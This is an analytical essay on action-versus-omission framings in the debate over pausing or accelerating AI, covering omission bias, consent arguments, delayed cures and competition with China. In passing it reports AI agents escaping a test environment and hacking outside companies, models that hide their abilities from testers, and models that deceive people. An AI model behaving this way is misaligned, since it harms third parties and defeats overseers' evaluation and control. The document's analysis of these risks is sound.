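# Action and inaction framings in arguments over pausing or accelerating AI

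## The dispute and the terms it turns on

Since 2023, researchers, company leaders and politicians have argued over whether the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should pause, slow down, continue or speed up. Much of the argument is about how likely a disaster is and how large the benefits would be, but part of it is about how to describe the choice. Suppose a government orders every company that trains the most capable AI systems to stop for one year. A supporter can describe the order as stopping a dangerous experiment that the companies are conducting on the public. An opponent can describe the same order as blocking cures for a year, leaving sick people without medicines they would have received because society failed to build what it could have built.

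Both descriptions can come from the same person. In one sentence of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast "is reckless". The verb "deprives" presents a failure to build as something that hurts people.

### Chronology

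- **22 March 2023:** The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit organisation, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- **16 October 2023:** The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, took the accelerationist side and wrote that any deceleration of AI would cost lives.
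- **22 October 2025:** The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon joined a call for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).
- **July 2026:** After OpenAI's own AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
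- **28 July 2026:** More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, though they did not ask for one yet, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
- **4 September 2026:** The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree on a common framework for pacing their work, in a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published.
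- **12 September 2026:** Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call to slow AI development, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

### Pause, ban, slowdown and acceleration

People in this dispute often use "pause" for any restraint on AI, which hides large differences in what they want and who would have to carry it out.

A pause is a temporary halt to training or deploying AI systems above some level of capability. The standard example is the 2023 proposal. Its companion document, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), explains that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market. Only the very few developers then able to train such systems would have to stop. The threshold might be set as an amount of computation, because the computation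 used in a training run is a fair proxy for the resulting system's power.

A laboratory can pause its own work, as Altman says OpenAI did. Laboratories can also pause together, and *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that frontier developers do so when tests of their models reveal dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute cited a precedent from biology, where scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA before the Asilomar conference of 1975 wrote rules for them. But the 2023 signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. A moratorium by a single state would bind only the companies within its reach, so states would have to act jointly to halt the work everywhere.

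A ban is a prohibition that either has no fixed end or lasts until a stated condition is met. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023 and called it a demand for a global ban. The burden of proof differs in practice, because a six-month pause ends unless someone renews it, while this prohibition would continue until someone shows that both conditions hold. It could therefore be short or permanent. The statement does not specify who should impose the prohibition. A laboratory can choose not to build superintelligence, but only a state can prohibit it, and a worldwide prohibition would require many states.

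In a slowdown, AI development continues, but more slowly than it otherwise would. Amodei calls this "pacing" and distinguishes it from a halt. Training and technical progress go on, but companies take enough time to align their models (make them behave as their developers intend) and build safeguards, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but still wanted the industry to slow down and proposed legislation that included speed limits. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given capability level arrive within a jurisdiction, which would also cover a temporary halt at that level.

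Amodei's first essay sorts the steps towards a slowdown by who must take them. On its own, a company can give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing so. This access lets others check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, though it doesn't slow anything itself. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, but some forms of that cooperation raise legal problems that only governments can remove. Last, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

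A single company can also work more slowly, but experts told Nolan that a company which did this alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The July 2026 letter signed by employees, as it appears in thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI progress.

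Acceleration is policy or conduct meant to make AI development faster than it would otherwise be. Andreessen defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". A company can accelerate by buying more chips, and a state can do it by repealing rules or paying for power stations. Each can do this without anyone else's consent, which is the main practical difference from an industry-wide pause or slowdown. A person can also oppose a pause without favoring acceleration. They may want development to continue at its present speed or, like Amodei, want it to slow down without a pause.

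### Acts, omissions and baselines

Commission means bringing about an outcome by doing something. A host who puts peanuts in the stew of a guest with a known allergy harms her by commission. Omission means letting an outcome happen by not doing something that was possible, as when another guest sees the peanuts go in and keeps quiet.

Whether a pause counts as action or inaction depends on whose conduct is under discussion. A laboratory in the middle of a training run pauses by ceasing to act, but a legislature with no AI law on its books has to pass one to impose a pause, and does nothing if it lets the laboratories work. So when a company builds a harmful system, the same harm follows from the company's action and from the inaction of the legislators who let it go ahead. When a pause delays cures, the legislators who forbade the work have acted, while a laboratory that stopped voluntarily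 has merely failed to help.

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by action as worse than equal harm allowed by inaction, when nothing relevant justifies the difference. Parents show this bias if they refuse a vaccine because they would have caused any side effect, even though the disease is more likely than the vaccine to cause their child equally serious harm.

The proviso about justification matters because philosophers disagree about whether the difference between doing and allowing harm matters morally in itself. James Rachels argued in 1975 that it does not. He imagined a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and a second man who comes in with the same plan, finds the child unconscious under the water after a fall, and watches him die. Rachels thought the second man no better than the first. Philippa Foot defended the distinction with another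 pair of cases. She argued that a driver on the way to save five people may leave a sixth without help, but may not run over somebody lying in the road to reach them. One person dies in each case, but most people see a difference between the two.

Suppose someone thinks a thousand deaths from a reckless AI system are worse than a thousand deaths from a late cure, only because somebody caused the first thousand. On Rachels's view this is a mistake, but on Foot's it may be a sound moral principle. Calling it a "bias" would assume that it is a mistake, which is the point in dispute. There are also reasons to treat the two cases differently that do not depend on this dispute, such as a difference in how certain the deaths are or in whether anybody consented to the risk.

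Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is the existing state of affairs. For example, a household might keep the same electricity tariff for years, though nobody in the house would choose it from a fresh list. Philosophers check for this bias with the reversal test, by asking whether people who reject a change would welcome the opposite one. Status quo bias is easy to confuse with omission bias, since leaving things as they are often means doing nothing. In AI, the two can favour different choices, because the existing state of affairs is one in which thousands of engineers train larger models. An engineer with omission bias would lean towards stopping, since any harm would then not be her doing, while one with status quo bias would lean towards carrying on. For a legislator where no AI law exists, both biases favour not passing one.

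A baseline is the course of events against which someone counts harms and benefits. An employee who receives a $600 bonus is $600 better off than last year, when there was no bonus, and $400 worse off than if her manager had paid the $1,000 he promised. Likewise, the one-year halt takes a year of medical progress away from people if the baseline is continued development, but takes nothing away if the baseline is a world in which nobody trains the next generation of systems. On that second baseline, training them adds a risk. The word "blocking" makes sense only on the first baseline, because one can only block something that would otherwise happen.

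### Framing and informing

A framing effect is a change in judgement that comes from describing the same options differently. Shoppers show it when they buy mince labelled "80 per cent lean" but leave the same mince on the shelf when it is labelled "20 per cent fat". An argument that adds information instead gives people a reason they did not have before. A shopper who puts the mince back after noticing that it is two days out of date has learned something about the meat, so her change of mind is not a framing effect.

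By this standard, the two descriptions of the one-year halt are not a clean example of framing, because they make different factual claims. "Stopping a dangerous experiment" includes the claim that the training is dangerous. "Blocking cures for a year" includes the claims that AI would produce cures and that the halt would delay them by the full year. Someone who changes her mind on hearing a claim she had never considered is responding to the claim itself. If it is false, the problem is misinformation rather than framing.

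A clear example of a framing effect holds the facts fixed. Suppose a year's pause would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 3 per cent to 2 per cent, but would also delay by a year a drug that saves 100,000 people annually. Pausing can be described as removing one percentage point of risk and losing 100,000 lives, or continuing can be described as adding one percentage point of risk and saving 100,000 lives. Both descriptions compare the same two outcomes, but from different baselines. A person who supports the pause after reading the first and opposes it after reading the second shows a framing effect. If she had previously believed the drug would save only a thousand people, either description would also have given her new information, and that alone could have changed her earlier opinion.

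If she saw both descriptions side by side and noticed that they amount to the same thing, she would have a reason to settle on a single answer. New information would not give her that kind of reason to return to her earlier view.

Much political speech falls in between. A speaker mentions the cures, leaves out the risk, and says nothing untrue. This reminds a listener who already believed in both the cures and the risk of only one of them, while another listener may be hearing of the cures for the first time. Researchers can give different messages to two random halves of a sample and measure how far the answers diverge, but they cannot tell from the gap alone whether people reacted to the wording or learned from it. A large gap is therefore weak evidence that the public is fickle, because many people may not have thought about AI and medicine before.

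The dispute over pausing AI raises three open questions that involve these terms. The first is which course of events should be the baseline, since that determines which side is proposing to act and which to refrain. The second is whether omission bias or status quo bias distorts either side's reasoning. The third is how much framing changes the opinions of people who have the same facts.

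## How pause advocates describe building as a harmful act

Advocates of a pause or ban usually describe AI development as something companies do to other people. In this view, the companies are endangering the public, and a pause simply makes them stop.

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, published three months before the Future of Life Institute's open letter, argued that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants governments to agree on a pause by treaty, makes its case to the general public in its *FAQ*. In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes the book's central sentence.

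### Who does what to whom

The table lists who acts, what they do and who suffers in the key sentences of these texts and of the two from the Future of Life Institute.

| Text | Agent | Verb | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | AI researchers | endanger | the world |
| Future of Life Institute, letter of 2023 | AI laboratories, then "we" | race, develop, deploy, then risk | "us" and "our civilization" |
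| PauseAI | AI companies | gamble | "our future" |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, in The Decoder | any company or group | builds | everyone on Earth |
| Future of Life Institute, Statement of 2025 | none | "development", a noun | none |

The 2023 letter describes different people as responsible from one paragraph to the next. It begins with laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race", which makes them sound unable to stop. PauseAI likewise attributes the race to "market dynamics". This framing softens the accusation against any one company, since its managers are responding to rivals, but it strengthens the case for outside intervention. The letter's signatories then ask whether "we" should automate away all the jobs or risk losing control of civilisation, as though humanity were making the choice together. They complain that "unelected tech leaders" are making it instead.

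The Statement on Superintelligence demands a prohibition without accusing anyone. The dangers, which range from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction, appear in a note above the demand, so people who disagree about them could sign the same sentence. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), accuses technology companies of pursuing a potentially dangerous technology "without guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent".

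Yudkowsky and Soares put this most bluntly, writing that if "any company or group" builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In their argument, the builder's motives make no difference and the builder dies too, which explains the phrase "global suicide bomb" in Penguin's description of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument hardly needs a premise about consent, because almost nobody would agree to certain death. Consent matters more to advocates who think the outcome is uncertain, since some people might then accept the risk while others refuse.

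### The argument in steps

None of these advocates writes the argument out as a list of premises, but their claims fit together like this:

1. Companies that train ever more powerful AI create a new risk of catastrophe.
2. They impose this risk on people who have not consented to it.
3. Imposing a grave risk on people without their consent needs a stronger justification than declining to give them a benefit.
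4. The companies have not produced a justification that strong.
5. So they must stop until someone produces one.

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks, because a new risk need not raise the total. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might help against it. Häggström himself judges the present risk from AI to be well into double digits. At that level, AI would have to reduce other risks by a very large amount to keep the total from rising, but his figure is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it in the essay.

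For premise 2, Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, but Sam Altman, Häggström writes, has asked very few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives his company may be risking. The leaders of the Manhattan Project also did not ask the rest of the world before they tested the first nuclear bomb in July 1945, when, on Häggström's account, some doubt remained about whether it could ignite the atmosphere.

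Premise 3 extends the distinction between doing and allowing harm to cover risks of harm. Foot's view supports it, but Rachels's does not. Grace comes closest to asserting it when she writes that AI researchers have no "moral right to endanger the world" that a demand for caution would violate. An advocate who sides with Rachels can still defend a version of the premise, because humanity can receive a late benefit but cannot recover from extinction. This defence works for humanity as a whole, but not for a patient who dies before the benefit arrives.

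Premise 4 places the burden of proof on the builders. The 2023 signatories wanted safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard borrowed from criminal trials. PauseAI's *AI not just coming for your job* says of companies that promise to work out safety as they go, "We would not accept this from any other industry."

Häggström gives the most specific reasons to think the companies cannot yet meet such a standard. The companies test models for dangerous abilities before release, but no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter in use. A capable model might also hide its abilities during the tests, so testers can trust the results only if they already know that the model is not deceiving them. Testing also puts staff at risk, because they find out whether a model is dangerously good at manipulating people by letting it talk to them.

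### Roulette, aircraft and drug trials

In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, an online discussion, a commenter asked what risk of death readers would accept for a chance at immortality or utopia, and whether they would give the same answer if the choice were a game of Russian roulette.

The Russian roulette comparison assumes that life without advanced AI is tolerably safe, because a player who declines is unharmed, while one who pulls the trigger with one bullet in six chambers has about a 17 per cent chance of dying. A man with a fatal illness might reasonably take that risk if the five empty chambers held a cure, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence with risky surgery for that reason. Roulette also lacks what the consent argument most needs, because the player points the gun at his own head, and premise 2 would require someone else to point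 it at him.

The risk accumulates over repeated releases. Häggström warns that a person who accepts a 2 per cent risk for one new model would presumably accept it for the next one, and for every rival's models too. If each release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity's chance of surviving them all would fall below half at the 35th release. But the risks may not be independent. If one safe release is evidence that similar models are safe, the total risk is lower.

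PauseAI instead asks readers to imagine an invitation to a test flight on a new plane whose engineers see a 14 per cent chance of a crash, and adds that "we're all boarding the AI plane". This comparison also assumes a safe alternative, since people who stay on the ground miss only a trip and none of them needs the flight to reach a hospital.

The 14 per cent is also less certain than it appears in the story. It is the mean of AI researchers' estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome, and a minority with high estimates pulls it up. The median, which PauseAI also gives, is only 5 per cent. These researchers were guessing about the future of a whole technology, whereas aircraft engineers would have analysed one machine. But even a 5 per cent chance of a crash would keep most people off a plane, so the argument still holds with the lower number.

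A drug trial without consent resembles the AI case more closely than roulette or the test flight does, because it includes people who would die without the new technology. Suppose a company puts an untested drug into a city's water supply, hoping to cure a disease that kills a few hundred residents every year. Most people would object even if the drug turned out to work, since nobody asked the residents. But the sick would lose something if the company waited for a proper trial.

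Drug regulation accepts some deaths that a delayed treatment might have prevented. Grace notes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while about 500,000 people a year died of it worldwide. She cites the ban as evidence that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution, and that an AI slowdown is therefore less radical than it sounds. An opponent of a pause could cite the same ban as evidence of the harm caution can do.

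### When advocates condemn inaction

Pause advocates also blame people for omissions. Grace thinks that if anyone in this dispute deserves the world's condemnation, it is probably the people building machines that could well end the world, along with those "standing by while it happens". PauseAI says that building superhuman AI "requires all of us to allow these companies to gamble with our future", and asks governments to "step in". Yudkowsky and Soares think that any single builder could cause the disaster and that everyone has a duty to prevent it. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, on their book's website, they call on humanity to ban advanced AI development worldwide for a long time.

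This language poses a problem for premise 3. If a legislator is at fault for standing by while a company builds AI, an opponent can ask why she is not also at fault for standing by while patients die of diseases that AI might have cured.

A pause advocate can answer that failing to stop a harm differs from failing to provide a cure. The legislator who does nothing about a reckless company lets someone else do harm, like the dinner guest who sees the peanuts go into the stew and keeps quiet, whereas no one is giving the patients their diseases. The advocate can consistently hold that people have a strict duty to stop others from inflicting harm and a looser duty to provide cures. But this answer works only if building AI counts as inflicting harm, so the advocate has to establish the premises about risk and consent before blaming anyone for standing by.

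### Arguments from expected outcomes

Much of the case for a pause compares what would probably happen under each choice, without distinguishing acts from omissions. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He does not treat this as proof, because decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. By the same method, 8,000 expected deaths from a delayed cure would be equally bad.

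Grace uses game theory against the claim that one side must race because its rivals will. In her model two players each choose whether to build powerful AI. Building costs one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both players lose ten units in a catastrophe. If they survive, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. One player's expected payoffs are:

| | The other player passes | The other player builds |
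|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If the rival passes, passing is better than building (0 against −1), and if the rival builds, building is better than passing (−6 against −10). Mutual restraint is therefore stable once both players expect it. With these payoffs, a player should build whatever the rival does if the chance of catastrophe is below 45 per cent, and should never build if it is above 90 per cent. Between those values, copying the rival is best.

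Grace stresses that she made up the numbers and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building. If the catastrophe is a loss of 100 units, building against a rival who passes is no longer worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 8 per cent. The 90 per cent threshold does not change, because in this game a second builder adds no danger, so a player who holds back while the rival builds is no safer.

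That result fits the strategy in PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, which says the movement does not expect any single company or country to pause and therefore wants an international agreement. A company could accept that everyone would be better off if all companies stopped, and still conclude from the same table that it should keep building until the others agree to stop.

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI also calls the pause "an instrument, not our end goal". It chose a pause because it buys time, and would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. Someone who accepts this reasoning can support a pause while agreeing with Rachels that causing a death is no worse than allowing one.

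### Whose consent counts

In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. Häggström considers extending this standard to AI but concludes that it would block too much. If everyone affected by a large project could veto it, nobody could build a power grid or change a country's road network, and the technological progress that made people richer would stop. But he notes that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson would not call an agreement "informed consent" if people could not opt out of it.

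Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it, and he says neither condition holds. The Statement on Superintelligence similarly requires "strong public buy-in" but does not specify how large a majority would be enough or who would measure it.

Collective consent avoids the veto problem, but a majority could still vote to expose a minority to a risk it rejects. An election in the United States, where most of the leading companies are, would also give people in Nigeria or Indonesia no say over a danger they share. In Hardin's announcement, Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, says that AI developers have not asked humanity whether their work is acceptable and that the institute has. The poll he refers to sampled only Americans, so it may show that the companies lack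 public support in the United States, but it does not measure opinion elsewhere.

The consent premise can also be used to object to a pause. Suppose a 60-year-old woman has an incurable disease, and a pause delays the AI system that would have found a treatment. She dies before the system is built, and no one asked her whether she agreed to the delay. If a lack of consent is enough to forbid building, it seems to forbid pausing too, and there is no option that everyone has agreed to.

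Grace acknowledges that although reaching the benefits a little later is fine for posterity, people alive now could die "on the cusp of a utopian eternity". She lists the hope of living to see those benefits among motives that are "less endorsable or less altruistic or more silly" than the arguments against slowing down. That description may fit someone who mainly wants to live forever, but it is unfair to a man who wants a cure for his daughter.

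Advocates can use Premise 3 to reply that a surgeon who refuses to take a kidney from an unwilling stranger does not need permission from the patient who would have received it. Similarly, the woman can accept a dangerous treatment for herself but cannot accept a danger on her neighbours' behalf, so stopping a company from imposing that danger does not require her consent. This reply depends on how large the danger is. People impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive to work, and Häggström would not object to an AI release that had a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of ending civilisation. Advocates therefore have to show both that nobody consented and that the risk is too large to impose without consent.

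Advocates most often reply that patients would lose less than the objection supposes. Grace suggests that further uses of existing techniques could help a lot with medicine and longevity, and that researchers might make faster progress against ageing if they switched from general systems to specialised medical ones. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and signatory whom Hardin quotes, wants companies to develop disease-curing tools rapidly without pursuing superintelligence. PauseAI would keep almost all existing AI legal.

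A pause would do patients little harm if these specialised tools can find most of the cures that a superintelligence would find, but anyone who needs a cure that only much more general systems can find would still have to wait. Grace says that others disagree with her about how much narrow systems can do, and she doesn't estimate how many treatments a pause would delay.

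## How opponents of a pause describe delay as a harmful omission

Opponents of a pause point to the patients who would wait longer for treatments. If a cure for a cancer arrives in fifteen years instead of five, the people who die of that cancer in between lose years of life that the earlier cure would have given them. Opponents object that society could have had the cure sooner and chose to wait.

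Andreessen turns this complaint into an accusation by calling the deaths that follow from preventing AI "a form of murder". He writes that AI can save lives "if we let it", and names car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death it could fix. How serious the accusation is depends on how much harm a delay would do. Opponents say it would postpone cures, reduce incomes and, less obviously, make AI more dangerous when it arrived.

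### Later cures

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives the most detailed medical forecast. He wrote the essay to describe a good future with AI, not to oppose a pause, but his forecast suggests what a delay would postpone. He considers how much AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would speed up progress in biology.

He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as frequent. The same researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to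 edit genes. Since most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, AI systems could work on many at once.

At that rate, 50 to 100 years of biological progress would take 5 to 10 years. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty summarises the predicted results, which range from preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases to eliminating most cancers. The 5 to 10 years start when the powerful AI exists, so a pause that delayed it by a year would delay each of these cures by about a year. Amodei admits that he used no rigorous method to compile his list of results.

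Some pause advocates would let specialised medical AI continue. Fortune (2023) responded to Andreessen by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. Amodei's own evidence partly supports this reply. He cites AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and AlphaProteo, which designs new proteins, as proof that AI can solve hard problems in biology, and he acknowledges that both are narrow tools.

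But he expects most of the gains to come from a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, runs them through robots or human staff, and invents new methods. A system that could do all this would be close to the general AI that a pause is meant to stop.

Clinical trials may also limit how quickly any AI can produce cures. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Teslo, 2026) responds to a later interview in which Amodei speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo distinguishes the chance that a drug works from the time it takes to find out. About 90 per cent of drugs that enter trials fail, and AI may lower that rate, but doctors must still recruit patients and follow them long enough to see a benefit.

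Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can test drugs for it on a type of rat whose responses predict human ones unusually well, and so about 84 per cent of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58 per cent across all diseases. Yet only two drugs for it are in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company must typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and wait three to five years for enough bones to break. This costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

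Amodei had partly anticipated this objection in 2024. He attributed much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit requires a very large trial, and he pointed out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. Osteoporosis is a hard case for his argument because, however well a drug works, a trial still has to wait for fractures to occur among the patients who don't receive it.

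Slow clinical trials reduce the harm a pause would do to patients, but less than they seem to. If a trial takes five years either way, a drug that AI discovers one year later still reaches patients one year later. The delay would matter less if AI discovered drugs faster than hospitals could test them, because many drugs would have had to wait for trials anyway.

Governments could also use a pause to speed up trials. Teslo recommends a system like Australia's, where an ethics committee approves most early trials and the regulator is only notified. Industry leaders told her informally that patients there start receiving drugs about twice as fast as in the United States.

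### Lower incomes

Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He says rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, so only technology can sustain growth forever. Better technology lets people produce more with the same effort, which lowers prices and raises wages.

He adds that the public gets most of the benefit, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. If the same were true of AI, a pause that cost AI companies $1 billion would cost everyone else about $49 billion. But Nordhaus's figure measures how the gains from past technologies were divided, not what the public would lose in an AI catastrophe.

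Lost growth can have lasting effects. Suppose incomes would grow by 2 per cent a year without new AI systems and by 5 per cent with them. A one-year pause would leave incomes about 3 per cent lower than without it, and the gap would persist because later growth would start from a smaller base. People would reach any given level of income about seven months later.

The delay might hurt poor countries most. Amodei puts income per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and hopes AI could eventually make poor countries richer than rich countries are today. He is less sure of this than of the medical gains, because corruption and weak institutions may hinder it.

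Pause advocates can reply that businesses would continue to adopt existing AI systems, so some of the growth would still happen. This reply is weaker when a measure affects the whole industry. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to halt data centre construction. Leicht expects in *Press Play To Continue* that such a halt would crash the AI market.

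Lost income also differs from a lost life because people can still become richer a year later. The difference is smaller for a family too poor to take a sick child to a doctor without that year's income.

### More dangerous AI

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) argues that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Pause advocates cannot dismiss this added risk as an acceptable tradeoff for safety, because it would itself make people less safe.

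One reason is that engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time and have to improve it by correcting what goes wrong. A pause in 2023 would have limited alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose thought GPT-4 already behaved fairly well, so researchers would have had fewer failures to learn from.

Belrose compares a pause with the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked mostly on theory and, in Belrose's view, achieved very little. The comparison is imperfect, because researchers in a 2023 pause would have had GPT-4 to experiment on.

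Amodei accepted much of this reasoning in September 2026 but reached a different conclusion. He wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying the alignment risks of the existing models was like learning human psychology from bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have plenty to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

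In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked outside companies. Researchers could not have seen such behaviour in the much weaker models of 2023, which supports Belrose's point about learning from real systems. But the attack also counts against Belrose's optimism in 2023 that alignment was keeping up.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, thinks in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that even two years would be far too short, and that it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. If he is right, safety researchers need time more urgently than stronger models. But Belrose could answer that they might spend many of those years on theories that no experiment could correct.

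Belrose's second worry is a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Most pause proposals restrict AI training but not chip research. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued, chips would be 16 times as cost-effective after a ten-year pause, and developers could suddenly train much stronger models. Researchers call this build-up of unused computing power a hardware overhang. Gradual progress lets them find faults in one system before they build a slightly stronger one, whereas a jump could leave them with a system much more powerful than any they have tested.

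This objection applies mainly to long pauses. At the same rate, chips would become only about 15 per cent more cost-effective during the six-month pause that the 2023 signatories wanted. Governments could also lift a long pause in stages, though Belrose doubts they would do so carefully and thinks some of the jump would remain even if they did. A halt to data centre construction might make the jump smaller, because developers would have fewer places to install the new chips.

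A pause could also help less careful developers catch up. The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, according to *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Belrose expects some researchers to move to countries without a pause, or to work remotely for employers there, and expects illegal laboratories to rent computing power abroad. Belrose concedes some of these predictions are probably wrong.

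These arguments are most convincing against a pause that only a few countries adopt. PauseAI wants an international agreement partly for this reason, but Belrose thinks such an agreement is very unlikely and that enforcing one might lead to permanent tyranny.

### Competition with China

Opponents of a pause argue that if the United States pauses and China does not, the United States will be where it was before when the pause ends, and China will have caught up. The argument appeals even to people who think AI is very dangerous, because its premise is that an authoritarian government would build AI anyway, not that building it is safe.

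In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that democracies gain a lead by "scaling quickly" and by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that he now wants a slowdown, but only one that does not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Donald Trump rejected even a slowdown on those terms, explaining that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, 2026).

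How much the United States can slow down on its own depends on the size of its lead. If it is nine months ahead and China's speed stays the same, American companies can lose up to nine months without falling behind. Chip controls might lengthen that time.

Lifland thinks the lead is much too short for the safety work needed. He would therefore pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

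Amodei's plan depends on China's willingness to negotiate. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei welcomed the steps the White House has since taken towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline is much easier to agree on than a slowdown.

Both governments can also make the competition argument. If Chinese officials hear an American president refuse to slow down, they have a reason to keep building, and American officials can then cite China's progress to justify that refusal. Each side would be copying the other, as in Grace's game.

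Opponents who make the competition argument also blame American legislators for an omission. They say that if legislators imposed a pause and China then built a dangerous AI first, the legislators would be at fault for letting it happen. Pause advocates similarly accuse legislators of standing by while companies build AI.

### The drug regulator

The argument that delay causes harm is often compared to an argument about drug approval. A regulator can make a mistake by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a useful one. Suppose one official approves a drug that kills 200 people, and another spends an extra year checking a heart drug that would have saved 5,000. The families of the 200 know which drug killed their relatives, and journalists can find out who approved it, but the families of the 5,000 will probably never learn that a drug could have helped. So the second official may keep her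 job even though her decision led to 25 times as many deaths, and other officials learn that waiting is safer for them.

Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months instead of nine. Occasionally someone can identify a person who died waiting for a treatment. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

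The analogy fits AI in that a legislator who wants to avoid blame could also give too little weight to deaths caused by delay. If a pause delayed a cancer treatment by a year, hardly any of the patients who died would know that the treatment might have saved them.

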